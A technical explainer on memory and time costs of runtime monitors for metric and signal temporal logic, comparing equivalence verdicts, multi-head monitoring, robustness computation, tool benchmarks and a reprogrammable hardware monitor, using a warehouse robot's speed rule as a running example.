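At event 0, a holds but b does not, and the next event comes one unit later. The formula is therefore true at event 0 exactly when a U[0,0] b is true at event 1. Events 1 and 2 have the same time-stamp, so neither formula's time interval shrinks between them, and the expression for event 0 is still X0. At event 2, a U[0,0] b is false because b does not hold and the next event has a later time-stamp. Substituting this value for X0 makes the formula false at event 0. The same step changes the expression for event 1 from X1 to X0, which is also the expression for event 2. The monitor reports that the formula will have the same value at both events and keeps only event 1. The b at event 3 makes the formula true at event 1, and the reported equivalence implies that it is also true at event 2.

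If a thousand events had time-stamp 2 and showed only a, the list would still hold at most two entries. Each new event would have the same expression as event 1, X1, so the monitor would drop it immediately.

The rule for "until" uses the gap δ, which the monitor can measure only when the next event arrives. The published pseudocode therefore outputs every verdict one event later than the table suggests, a delay of 20 milliseconds for the robot. The program accompanying the earlier paper outputs the verdict on the current event immediately if that verdict does not depend on the next event.

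### The space bounds

Let n be the number of subformulas, including shifted versions, and d the formula's horizon. A Boolean expression with n variables takes space at most proportional to 2^n in a suitable normal form, and there are 2^(2^n) logically different ones. Basin and colleagues use these two facts to bound the memory for three modes of their algorithm, which differ only in step 5. The bounds hold up to a constant factor:

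| Mode | Undecided events that it merges | Memory for expressions at time-stamp τ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | none | 2^n × (n + number of events with time-stamps from τ − d to τ) |
| Local | equivalent events with the same time-stamp | d × 2^(2^n + n) |
| Global | all equivalent events | 2^(2^n + n) |

Only the naive bound includes the number of events. The other two depend only on the formula, but they leave out the labels that identify which event a verdict belongs to. The monitor labels each event with a time-stamp and an offset, such as "the third event with time-stamp 2", because numbering events from the start of the run would make the labels grow with the logarithm of the trace length. The theorem treats a time-stamp as taking constant space, for example 32 bits. The offset can be as large as the event rate, so it takes about 6 bits at 50 events per time-stamp and 20 bits at a million.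 Memory use is called "almost" independent of the event rate because the space for the offset grows with the logarithm of that rate.

In their earlier paper, Basin and colleagues recommend the local mode because its equivalence verdicts link only events with the same time-stamp and, in their tests, it used about as much memory as the global mode. The global mode is better for formulas without a deadline. For example, the formula "p holds again and again forever" has an infinite horizon, and both other modes eventually run out of memory on it. The global mode runs in bounded memory, but it outputs only equivalences, never true or false, because no finite run can show whether such a formula holds.

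### How serious is the double exponential?

Basin and colleagues argue that heavy dependence on the formula is usually tolerable, because formulas are short and fixed while streams are long. But their bound, taken literally, is too loose to be useful for planning. For the formula a U[0,1] b, n = 4, so the bound allows 65,536 different expressions, while the monitor in the example never kept more than two.

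The robot rule shows an even larger gap. With time-stamps in half-seconds, the part to check at each sample is p → F[0,1] G[0,4] s, which has two versions of "eventually" and five of "always". Even with only these seven as variables, there are 2^128 different expressions, or about 3 × 10^38. But only simple combinations arise, such as "G[0,3] s or F[0,0] G[0,4] s", and working through the cases gives only 13 of them if every half-second contains at least one sample. In global mode the list of undecided samples therefore never keeps more than 13 entries, whether the robot takes 50 samples a second or 50,000.

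Some formulas need a lot of memory, whatever the algorithm. In *Multi-Head Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, Raszyk, Basin and colleagues construct a formula with m propositions and a marker e. The formula is true at the first event if, among the events with the next time-stamp, an event before the marked one has the same combination of the m propositions as the marked one. A monitor that reads each event once has to store which combinations have occurred. There are 2^m combinations and so 2^(2^m) possible sets of them, and distinguishing these sets takes at least 2^m bits. For m = 20 this is 131 kB, although the formula's length grows only in proportion to m. Exponential memory is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, but this argument leaves open whether doubly exponential memory is.

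Doubly exponential bounds are common for monitors. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives one for the standard construction for untimed temporal logic, and the two automata in the procedure by Ho and colleagues also have one. Storing the current state of those automata takes only exponentially many bits, but a list of undecided events could in principle grow to doubly exponential length during the run, which is worse for a robot with fixed working memory.

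Processing time also matters in a live system. No known method can quickly decide in every case whether two Boolean expressions are equivalent, and the monitor does this several times per event. Basin and colleagues report that the comparisons in their experiments were easy. A robot with 20 milliseconds per sample would still need a limit on the worst-case processing time for its own formula.

### The unit of time matters

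The event rate depends on what the time-stamps count. If every sample from the warehouse robot has its own time-stamp, the event rate is 1 at any sampling frequency. But a faster sensor then makes the constants in the formula larger, which increases n, so the memory bound still depends on the sampling rate.

Half-second time-stamps avoid this, but they change the rule. Samples at 1.00 s and 1.98 s have consecutive time-stamps, so the coarse rule lets the robot take almost a second to slow down instead of half a second. A finer unit, such as a tenth of a second, reduces this error but increases n. The algorithm is most useful when many events already share a time-stamp and the rule does not distinguish between them, as in a log of software messages with deadlines in whole seconds.

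Shared time-stamps also explain why the result doesn't contradict the lower bound of r × d bits for "the lamp is on exactly d seconds later". The proof of that bound relies on a rule that gives each sample its own deadline. With whole-second time-stamps, "exactly 5 seconds later" allows any event whose time-stamp is 5 higher. All the samples with a person near in the same second therefore depend on the same later events, and one undecided event can represent them.

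### What a safety supervisor can do with an equivalence verdict

A safety supervisor is a program that acts on the monitor's output, for example by stopping the robot. A supervisor that only has to stop the robot at the first violation can ignore equivalence verdicts, because the monitor always drops the later of two equivalent events, which guarantees a plain verdict on the earliest violation. If the monitor had dropped the earliest violation, j, as equivalent to an earlier event i, then i would also be a violation, and j would not be the earliest. Event j therefore stays on the list until its expression becomes false, which eventually happens if the formula's future operators have upper time limits.

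Because the monitor reports verdicts out of order, its first alarm may be for a later violation while an earlier event is still undecided. This makes no difference to a supervisor that stops the robot at any alarm.

If a supervisor also has to count how many samples violated the rule, it can keep one counter for each undecided event. When an equivalence verdict arrives, the supervisor adds the dropped event's count to that of the matching event. When the matching event gets a plain "false", the supervisor adds its count to the total. There are never more counters than entries in the monitor's list, and the number of bits in each counter grows only logarithmically with its count.

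Recording a plain verdict for every event takes more memory. Something has to store each equivalence until its verdict is known, and the number of stored equivalences can grow with the event rate. Raszyk and colleagues object that reporting equivalences leaves the demanding part of the work to the monitor's user. A robot's supervisor usually runs on the same computer as the monitor, so keeping a full record of verdicts would use up the memory the monitor saved. It makes more sense to write the equivalences to a log and resolve them after the shift.

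### Reading the trace more than once

Raszyk and colleagues get plain verdicts in the original order by storing the trace and reading it in several places. Their multi-head monitor has a separate reading position, called a head, for each occurrence of a proposition in the formula. The heads move only forwards, each at its own pace.

One of their examples is the formula (a S[0,4] b) ∨ (a U[0,4] b). On their sample trace, the part of the monitor for "since" can evaluate the first event after reading only that event, but the part for "until" must read up to the fourth event, where b first occurs. A monitor with one head would therefore have to store the results for "since" at the second, third and fourth events. In the multi-head monitor, the heads for "since" read those events later, when the results for "until" are ready.

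For the robot rule, the head that reads s runs about 125 samples ahead of the head that reads p. The monitor needs no shift register for p because it can read the old values from the stored trace. The method also avoids the exponential lower bound, since a second head can reread the earlier combinations after the marked event appears.

The monitor's own memory is at most proportional to the formula's size plus the sum of its time limits, multiplied by the logarithm of the trace length and of the time-stamps. A later version by Raszyk and colleagues handles metric dynamic logic, which adds regular expressions to MTL. Its memory does not depend on the time limits either, if each stored number counts as one unit. This helps when the limits are large, such as 259,200 seconds (three days). But both the memory and the number of heads can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. *VYDRA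 MDL* formally proves this monitor correct in the proof assistant Isabelle.

These bounds do not count the memory used to store the trace. Because the heads never move backwards, a system can delete events that all of them have passed and add new ones at the end, which comes close to monitoring a live run. But it must keep everything between the slowest head and the fastest. For the robot rule, that is the last 2.5 seconds of samples, and the number of samples grows with the sampling rate, as the shift register did. This moves the storage out of the monitor but does not reduce it, and the monitor now has to fetch old samples while the controller is running.

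In *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) list Aerial, which implements the algorithm with equivalence verdicts, and Hydra, which implements multi-head monitoring, among the state-of-the-art tools. They consider online monitors especially useful for systems that run indefinitely, because these monitors don't require a log of every event. For the same reason, a monitor that reads each sample once suits a small on-board computer. Multi-head monitoring is better suited to checking the robot's log after a shift, when the trace is already on disk and an investigator wants a plain verdict for every sample.

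## Can the margin of safety be computed in fixed memory?

The monitors described so far report whether the robot obeys its rule, but not by how much. Near a person, a robot moving at 0.29 m/s and one moving at 0.05 m/s both count as slow, but a small measurement error could change the verdict only for the faster one. Robustness measures this margin. To compute it, a monitor has to store real numbers where a yes-or-no monitor stores bits. Some rules need only one stored number however long the run is, but a rule with a time window can need one for every sample in the window.

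### From true and false to numbers

Researchers have defined robustness in several ways. The version based on minimum and maximum is the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). It gives every formula a value at each time t:

- f(x) > 0 has the value f(x) at time t.
- ¬φ has the value of φ with the sign reversed.
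- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two values, and "φ or ψ" has the larger.
- G[a,b] φ has the smallest value that φ takes between t + a and t + b.
- F[a,b] φ has the largest value that φ takes between t + a and t + b.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, take each moment t′ between t + a and t + b, and find the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and the lowest value of φ from t until just before t′. The formula has the largest of these results.

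The past operators work the same way over earlier times. The run satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. Zero can occur in either case, since at exactly 0.3 m/s both "speed is below 0.3" and its negation have the value zero.

For the robot, s has the value 0.3 − v and p has the value 1.5 − d. The arrow in p → ψ means "not p, or ψ", so its value is the larger of d − 1.5 and the value of ψ. The table applies the rules to a short run with a sample every half second:

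| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Speed v | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| not p, or d − 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| s, or 0.3 − v | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| G[0,2] s | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.1 | | | | |
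| F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.1 | | | | |
| p → F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The blank entries make no difference, because s cannot exceed 0.3 and d − 1.5 is already larger. The outer "always" takes the smallest number in the bottom row, so the run has a robustness of 0.05. This number comes from the speed of 0.25 m/s at 3.0 s. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls such a moment the critical time point.

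Measurement errors smaller than the robustness cannot change the verdict, because errors in a set of numbers change their minimum or maximum by no more than the largest single error. If every distance is accurate to better than 0.05 m and every speed to better than 0.05 m/s, the real run also satisfied the rule.

In *A Compositional Framework for Algebraic Quantitative Online Monitoring over Continuous-time Signals*, Mamouras, Chattopadhyay and Wang distinguish the robustness degree, which Fainekos and Pappas defined as a distance between signals, from the value that the min and max rules produce. The rules give a cautious estimate of the degree, so the true margin may be wider. For example, "the speed is below 0.3 m/s, or it is not" stays true however the speed changes, but its estimated robustness at 0.3 m/s is zero.

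### One register for a rule without a deadline

An operator that covers the whole run need not be expensive. The robustness of "always slow" is the lowest value of s so far, which the monitor can keep in a single register. A harder case is "whenever a person is near, the robot eventually slows down". In numbers this is G(a ∨ F y), with a = d − 1.5 and y = 0.3 − v. After samples 0 to n its value is

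W = min(c_0, …, c_n), where c_i = max(a_i, y_i, …, y_n)

Every new y can raise all the earlier terms, so it looks as though the monitor must store each of them. Deshmukh and colleagues show that it needs only W. When the next sample arrives, with values a′ and y′:

1. Each old term c_i becomes max(c_i, y′), and the new sample adds the term max(a′, y′).
2. The new value is therefore W′ = min(max(c_0, y′), …, max(c_n, y′), max(a′, y′)).
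3. Min and max distribute over each other, so min(max(c_0, y′), max(c_1, y′)) = max(min(c_0, c_1), y′). In other words, raising every number to at least y′ and then taking the smallest gives the same result as taking the smallest and then raising it to at least y′.
4. Applied to all the old terms, this gives max(min(c_0, …, c_n), y′), which is max(W, y′).

The update is

W′ = min(max(W, y′), max(a′, y′))

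On the run in the table, W is 0.5 at the start, −0.1 at 0.5 s, 0.1 at 1.0 s and 0.2 from 1.5 s onwards. It recovers because the robot slows down after the person comes near. A negative W only describes the run as though it had ended at that sample, so it is not an alarm. Deshmukh and colleagues call W nominal robustness in the longer 2017 version of their paper.

The same method works for other formulas without time limits:

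| Formula | Registers | Update |
|---|---|---|
| G a | 1 | W′ = min(W, a′) |
| a U y | 2 | U′ = max(U, min(M, y′)), then M′ = min(M, a′) |
| G(a ∨ F y) | 1 | W′ = min(max(W, y′), max(a′, y′)) |
| G F y | 0 | the result is y′ |
| F(a ∧ F y) | 2 | M′ = max(M, a′), then T′ = max(T, min(M′, y′)) |

For "until", M is the lowest value of a before the new sample and U is the result. The 2015 paper prints an update for M that also includes y′, so one low value of y would hold down every later result.

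The 2017 version extends the method to every formula built from unbounded operators. The new value is a maximum of terms, each combining the latest sample with one stored number, or register. An "or" needs as many registers as its two halves combined, while an "always" can turn k registers into as many as 2^k. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the total as exponential in the length of the formula, but their count grows exponentially again at each nested "always", so the proof gives a weaker bound for deep nesting. Simplification often removes most of the registers, for example reducing G(a ∨ F y) from three to one.

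The registers do not need more digits as the run goes on, because min and max only select one of their inputs. Each register therefore holds an earlier measurement, shifted by a constant and perhaps with its sign reversed.

### Why a time window costs more

At 50 Hz, a monitor can check whether "the robot has been slow for the last two seconds" is true with a 7-bit counter. A counter is not enough to compute the statement's robustness, which is the minimum of s over a sliding window of 101 samples.

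Suppose the robot brakes steadily for two seconds, so that s rises at every sample, and then stands still. At each step the oldest value leaves the window and the next one becomes the minimum. Over the next 100 samples the monitor's output repeats the values from the braking, in order, so the monitor must have stored them all. If the speed sensor distinguishes 256 levels, telling the possible sequences apart takes about 300 bits. With two levels, the same calculation gives 7 bits, the size of the counter.

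A falling signal is cheaper, because an old value can never be the minimum again once a smaller one has arrived. Lemire's algorithm, which Deshmukh and colleagues adapt to signals with uneven time steps, uses this fact. It keeps values in a double-ended queue, a list that allows removals at both ends. For each new sample, the monitor:

1. removes values from the back of the queue as long as they are greater than or equal to the new one;
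2. adds the new value at the back, with its time;
3. removes the value at the front if it has left the window;
4. reports the value at the front, which is the minimum.

With half-second samples, the two-second window holds five values. On the run in the first table, the queue changes like this:

| Time | New value of s | Queue, oldest value first | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 0.2 | −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.5 |
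| 2.5 s | 0.1 | −0.2, 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3.0 s | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3.5 s | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

These minima match the values of G[0,2] s two seconds earlier. One sample can trigger many removals, for instance when the robot suddenly accelerates after braking for two seconds. But each value enters the queue once and leaves it at most once, so the average work per sample is constant, which is called constant amortised time. For a sliding maximum, the comparisons are reversed.

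The past version of the robot rule needs the same parts as before, with numbers in place of bits:

| Part of the rule | Yes or no | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| O[125,125] p | 125 bits | 125 numbers |
| H[0,100] s | 7 bits | up to 101 numbers |
| O[0,25] of the row above | 5 bits | up to 26 numbers |
| Total | 137 bits | up to 252 numbers |

Stored as 64-bit numbers, these take about 2 kB, compared with 18 bytes for the yes-or-no monitor. The total still does not depend on the length of the run, but all three parts now grow in proportion to the sampling rate. A coarse sensor limits this growth for the two queues because the numbers in a queue are all different. With a 256-level sensor, each queue holds at most 256 entries, however fast the sensor samples.

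### Bounding the final value before the run ends

The past version of the rule reports each value 2.5 seconds late. Deshmukh and colleagues offer an alternative that works with future operators, the robust satisfaction interval. It contains every value that the formula's robustness could still take, given the samples so far. Each sample that has arrived contributes its exact value, and each one still to come contributes the sensor's whole range. The monitor then applies the min and max rules separately to the lower and upper ends. If the upper end is negative, the run has certainly violated the formula, and if the lower end is positive, the run has certainly satisfied it.

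Take the requirement that starts at 0.5 s in the first table, when a person is 1.4 m away. If the robot's speed is always between 0 and 1 m/s, then s lies between −0.7 and 0.3. The two-second slow stretch can start at 0.5 or 1.0 s, so the intervals develop as follows:

| Latest sample | Slow stretch from 0.5 s | Slow stretch from 1.0 s | Whole requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | −0.7 to −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
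| 1.0 s | −0.7 to −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 2.5 s | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 3.0 s | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The lower end never drops below −0.1, because the person was only 0.1 m inside the limit. If the robot had sped up to 0.8 m/s at 1.5 s, both stretches would have had values of −0.5 or less, and the monitor would have established that the requirement's value was exactly −0.1 a second and a half before the end of the horizon.

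Deshmukh and colleagues prove that their rules compute an interval containing every possible value. They also state that this interval is the exact range, but the proof does not show this. The interval can be too wide when a signal appears twice in a formula, which delays a verdict but never makes it wrong. For example, "the speed is below 0.3 m/s, or it is not" cannot be false, but for a future moment the rules give an interval that includes negative values.

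Intervals also take more memory than single values. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, counted the entries their monitor stored for a nested rule at one sample per second. Whenever the signal was above 0.5 during a 1,000-second window, it had to fall below 0 within 100 seconds. Yes-or-no monitoring stored 3 entries on average and at most 4. Robustness took 105 on average and at most 686, and intervals took 1,111 on average and at most 1,202. The sliding-window queue removes few entries here because intervals often overlap, so a new one does not clearly replace an old one. For an "until" with a 1,000-second limit, all the methods stored about 2,000 entries, because the tool has no such shortcut for "until".

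### Bounded memory for timed formulas

Deshmukh and colleagues combine registers and windows in one theorem. It covers formulas such as G φ, φ U ψ, G F φ and G(φ ∨ F ψ), where φ and ψ may contain timed operators. Let w be the longest horizon of these inner parts and Δ the smallest gap between samples. If w is finite and the monitor's designer knows Δ in advance, the memory is at most proportional to

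k = w/Δ, rounded up

For the robot rule, w is 2.5 seconds and Δ is 0.02 seconds, so k is 125. The monitor keeps an interval for each sample whose value is not yet exact, with at most k such samples at a time. When a value becomes exact, the monitor merges it into a register that summarises all the exact values so far. The smallest gap Δ bounds the memory, as bounded variability did for yes-or-no monitors.

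The 2017 version extends the result to all of STL. It first applies the rewriting by Ho and colleagues, which moves unbounded operators out of bounded ones, and then uses registers for the older part of the run and queues for the recent part. The paper outlines this extension without proving it in full. The theorem on unbounded operators is also stated for intervals, but its proof concerns nominal robustness. This matters because Deshmukh and colleagues note that for many formulas without deadlines, including G(φ → F ψ), the interval covers the whole possible range for the entire run. A monitor can compute such an interval in fixed memory, but the interval carries no information.

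Their experiments measured time but not memory. They used the intervals to stop simulations as soon as the outcome was certain. One test used an industrial diesel engine model that took five seconds to simulate one second of operation, with 1,000 runs for each of five requirements. Early stopping saved between 8% and 22% of about 33 hours for each of four requirements. For the fifth, no run could stop early, and monitoring added less than 0.2% to the simulation time.

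A second experiment used a tool that grades students' robot programs in simulation. Early stopping saved up to 24% of simulation time, but it saved more than 10% in only four of the nine tests, not in a majority as the paper reports. The paper also reports an overhead of under 1%, which holds for seven of the nine. In one test, monitoring took 25 minutes and saved only six minutes of simulation. Early stopping is therefore worthwhile when simulation is slow and failures show up early.

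### Truth values that are neither bits nor numbers

Min and max do for numbers what "and" and "or" do for truth values. Mamouras and colleagues build a monitor that works for both numbers and truth values, using a complete lattice. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which any collection of values has a greatest lower bound, which replaces "and", and a least upper bound, which replaces "or". *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (2026) likewise treats yes-or-no satisfaction and robustness as two cases of one algebra.

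A lattice can also represent sensor error. If the robot measures its speed as 0.27 m/s with an error of up to 0.05 m/s, then s lies between −0.02 and 0.08, and the monitor can carry this interval through the formula. The width of this interval comes from sensor error, whereas the width of a robust satisfaction interval comes from samples that have not arrived yet.

Lemire's queue relies on being able to say which of two values is smaller. With intervals this may be impossible. The greatest lower bound of [0, 3] and [1, 2] is [0, 2], which is neither of them. Deshmukh and colleagues get around this by keeping one queue for the lower ends and another for the upper ends. Mamouras and colleagues use a more general method, which works for any associative operation, that is, one where the grouping of the values does not affect the result:

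1. Newer values go into a right-hand buffer, and the monitor keeps their combined value.
2. Older values are in a left-hand buffer. For each one, the monitor stores the combination of that value with all the newer ones in the same buffer.
3. The result for the window combines the oldest entry's stored combination with the combined value of the right-hand buffer.
4. When the left-hand buffer is empty, the monitor moves the whole right-hand buffer into it and calculates the combinations again, from newest to oldest.

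The last step takes about n operations for a window of n values, but it runs only about once every n samples, so the amortised time per sample is again constant. The method always stores the whole window, even when a queue would hold a single number, so its memory use does not depend on the signal's values and is easier to plan for.

Mamouras and colleagues apply this to continuous time by representing a signal as alternating points and open segments. They build each monitor from small blocks. Each block's output is guaranteed to have a fixed delay relative to its input, and to change at a limited rate if the input does. A window of length D needs 2 × D × V memory locations, where V is the largest number of points and segments in any unit of time. At 50 Hz, V is about 100, so the two-second window needs about 400 locations. Where a monitor combines the outputs of two blocks with different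 delays, it also needs a buffer, like the register for p in the robot monitor.

The theorem requires that every future operator have an upper time limit and that the input have bounded variability. The monitor then uses memory that is at most exponential in the length of the formula and does not depend on the length of the run. The bound is exponential because the formula's length counts the digits in its time limits, and a window of 1,000 seconds takes only four digits but may need thousands of entries. The result also needs the distributive law that made the one-register update possible, which lets the monitor split φ S[0,b] ψ into O[0,b] ψ and φ S ψ. These need one window and one register, respectively.

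*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) describes a robustness monitor with bounded memory for a more expressive logic, again for formulas that depend on only a limited stretch of the future.

### Does the number measure safety?

Computing robustness means comparing quantities with different units, such as 0.1 m of distance and 0.05 m/s of speed in the first table. Suppose a requirement is violated, with d − 1.5 at −0.1 m and the best slow stretch at −0.05 m/s. The robustness is the larger number, −0.05. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the second value becomes −0.18 and the robustness becomes −0.1. Changing the units never changes the sign, so the verdict stays the same, but the size of the margin depends partly on which units are chosen.

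One solution is to scale every signal by its range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) converts robustness to a number between 0 and 1 in this way. Scaling can reverse the order of two runs, so that the run with the lower scaled robustness has the higher unscaled robustness. The designer also has to choose the ranges, and for a safety margin there must be a physical reason for that choice.

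A more serious criticism is that a single moment determines the score. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this locality, and uses the term masking to describe how the rest of the run is then ignored. A robot that comes within 0.05 m/s of the limit once in a shift gets the same score as one that does so every minute. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) gives an example of two runs that have the same score even though one is strictly worse.

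That paper also studies an additive version, which combines two positive values x and y under "and" as 1/(1/x + 1/y). Two margins of 0.1 give 0.05, while 0.1 and 1.0 give about 0.09, so the larger margin still has some effect. But the paper finds that this version is not always better, since a large margin early in a run can distort the result. Averaging over time is another option, but it would remove the queue's memory advantage, because a sliding average must store every value in the window to subtract it when it leaves.

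*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several robustness measures and finds different properties in each. The main argument for plain min and max is that the sign of the result reliably shows whether the specification was met. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) calls this property soundness, and adds that a value close to zero means a small change in the signal could reverse the verdict. A simple average lacks this property, since hours of safe driving could outweigh one collision. Focusing on the worst moment suits an alarm, but it discards most of the evidence when comparing two controllers after a shift.

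Masking also affects monitoring during the run. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10. The speed passes 10 at time 20 and reaches 15 at time 30, which puts the upper end of the interval at −5. The upper end stays there for the rest of the run because the interval can only shrink, so the monitor shows neither the recovery at time 35 nor a second violation between 40 and 45.

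Their alternative reports how close the present moment is to contributing to a violation. For the speed rule this is 10 minus the current speed, so it falls as the vehicle speeds up and rises as it slows down. No information is lost, because the lowest value so far equals the upper end of the original interval. In their tests on two car models, monitoring took between 2% and 93% longer than with ordinary intervals, but always less than a tenth of the total simulation time. The remedy for the warehouse robot is even simpler. The past version of the rule already produces a value at every sample, and only the register for the outer "always" hides later changes, so a supervisor can read both the current value and the register.

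Robustness measures how far the robot is from breaking the rule, and it reflects the danger to a person only as well as the rule does. The warehouse rule sets the same speed limit everywhere within 1.5 m of a person, so a robot moving at a steady 0.2 m/s has a margin of 0.1 whether it passes at 1.4 m or at 10 cm. Changing the formula for combining the numbers would not fix this. If closeness should count, the rule needs a lower speed limit at shorter distances.

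## How much memory do working monitors use?

The warehouse monitor carries 137 bits from one sample to the next, but a running program also needs memory for libraries, input buffers and whatever its programming language reserves. These can take far more space than the formula's state. Benchmarks often report only running time, which gives some indication of memory use when a monitor slows down because its stored data has grown.

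### Aerial at rising event rates

Basin and colleagues measured the peak memory of Aerial, which reports equivalence verdicts, and two other tools. MonPoly monitors a first-order temporal logic and queues events until it can decide them, and Montre searches a stream for timed regular expressions. Each stream covered 100 time units at an average of 100 to 100,000 events per unit, so the largest had about ten million events. The four formulas in this test included F[0,5] p and p U[0,5] (q U[2,6] r). Some streams repeated the same event throughout, which is often the worst case for a monitor.

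Aerial's memory use stayed constant as the event rate rose, while the other tools used more. A second test used random formulas with up to 100 subformulas, at 100 events per time unit. For the largest formulas, average memory use was 12 MB for Aerial, 100 MB for MonPoly and 250 MB for Montre. Montre's figure is the least reliable, because more than 82% of its runs hit the 100-second time limit. Montre also requires strictly increasing time-stamps, so the researchers had to give it a finer clock and scale up its time limits.

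These figures cover the whole process, including the runtime system of OCaml, the language Aerial is written in. Even 12 MB is 250 times the working memory of a microcontroller with 48 kB. The researchers discarded the tools' output, so the measurements exclude any memory a user would need to store equivalences until their verdicts arrive.

### Reelay and the cost of long delays

Ulus tested Reelay, which marks future samples in advance, against Aerial and MonPoly in 2026. The traces had up to a million steps, or about five and a half hours at 50 Hz. The table gives total running times in seconds for a million steps, with q true very often:

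| Formula | Aerial | MonPoly | Reelay |
|---|---|---|---|
| p S[1,6] q | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.37 |
| p S[1,600] q | 402 | 36.8 | 0.37 |
| O[6,6] q | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| O[600,600] q | 294 | 15.3 | 10.5 |

Each tool slows down when it has to store more. Aerial tracks a separate version of the formula for every shift of the interval, so it slows down as the time limit grows. MonPoly stores every q in the window. Reelay can merge its marks for p S[1,600] q, but not for O[600,600] q on this input. Ulus chose that formula to find Reelay's worst case. The rewritten robot rule contains the same kind of formula, with a delay of 125 samples instead of 600.

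Basin and colleagues had found that the size of the interval had little effect on any of their tools. But their plots only cover intervals up to roughly 100 time units, so the two results don't conflict.

On 30 more typical rules, Reelay took between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds per million steps, MonPoly between 4.8 and 9.6, and Aerial between 2.9 and 363. Reelay is faster than MonPoly partly because it is written in C++, while the other two are written in OCaml. All three would be fast enough for one robot, since even 402 seconds per million steps is only 0.4 milliseconds per sample, and the robot has 20 milliseconds for each sample.

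### Thirty rules in one block of memory

A robot usually has to obey many rules, and separate monitors repeat work when the rules have parts in common. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (Demir and Ulus, 2026) describes LoomRV, which combines a set of past-time rules into one graph. Each distinct subformula appears only once, and LoomRV treats p ∧ q and q ∧ p as the same. For the pair O[0,10] (p ∧ q) and H(p ∧ q), this reduces the number of nodes from eight to five.

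LoomRV keeps the marked intervals for all the rules in two blocks of memory. At each step, it reads the previous state from one block, writes the new state into the other from start to end, and then swaps them. It reserves both blocks when the monitor starts and never requests more memory.

It sizes its memory blocks for the worst case. An operator that looks back at most b steps can have about b/2 separate marked intervals, so N nodes with a longest delay of B need memory proportional to at most N × B. For the three timed operators in the rewritten robot rule, the limits are 63, 50 and 13 intervals. With two 32-bit numbers per interval and two blocks, they need about 2 kB, compared with 18 bytes for the hand-built monitor. Demir and Ulus report that actual use stayed well below the limit in their experiments, but give no memory measurements.

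They do give running times for 30 rules over a million steps, with input in JSON, a text format:

| Set-up | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 30 Reelay monitors, one after another | 9.34 |
| One Reelay monitor for all 30 rules joined by "and" | 6.38 |
| 30 LoomRV monitors, one after another | 4.42 |
| One shared LoomRV monitor | 0.80 |

Much of the last improvement comes from reading the input once instead of 30 times. In another test, with ten rules that had little in common, sharing removed only 23% of the nodes, but the shared monitor was 3.2 times as fast as ten separate LoomRV monitors. With a compact binary input format, which takes less time to read, it was only 1.5 times as fast.

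### A reprogrammable monitor in hardware

A monitor built as a circuit has a fixed amount of memory, set when it is manufactured, but its rule is hard to change later. Engineers often use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic they can rewire, but these run more slowly than ordinary circuits and take time to reconfigure. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed circuit that loads a new formula as a short program.

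The circuit has 16 processing elements and 16 queues. Each element can compute "and", "or", "not" or "implies", or pass its input through unchanged. The result then updates a queue whose cells hold true, false or maybe. For F[0,2] q, "the lamp comes on within two steps", each step works like this:

1. Every value moves along one cell, and a new maybe enters at cell 0.
2. If the lamp is on, every maybe in cells 0 to 2 becomes true. If it is off, a maybe in cell 2 becomes false, because its time is up.
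3. The value in cell 3 leaves the queue as the verdict on the step three steps earlier.

| Step | Lamp | Queue after the update, newest first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | maybe | none |
| 1 | off | maybe, maybe | none |
| 2 | off | maybe, maybe, false | none |
| 3 | on | true, true, true, false | step 0: false |
| 4 | off | maybe, true, true, true | step 1: true |

The largest version accepts 16 propositions, 16 operators and time limits of up to 256 steps. At two bits per cell, its queues hold only 1 kB in total. The chip occupies 0.55 mm², about 0.14% of a typical 400 mm² processor, and most of that area goes to the wires and switches that connect the queues to the processing elements. It runs at 1.25 GHz with one verdict per clock cycle. The area and speed figures come from simulation and from design software using a 32-nanometre teaching library, as nobody has manufactured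 the chip.

The circuit cannot handle every formula within these three limits, although Hebballi and colleagues state that it can. An "until" takes three processing elements, or two if its interval starts at zero, so at most eight fit. A queue can also fill up in a nested formula, where an operator's faster input has to wait for the slower one.

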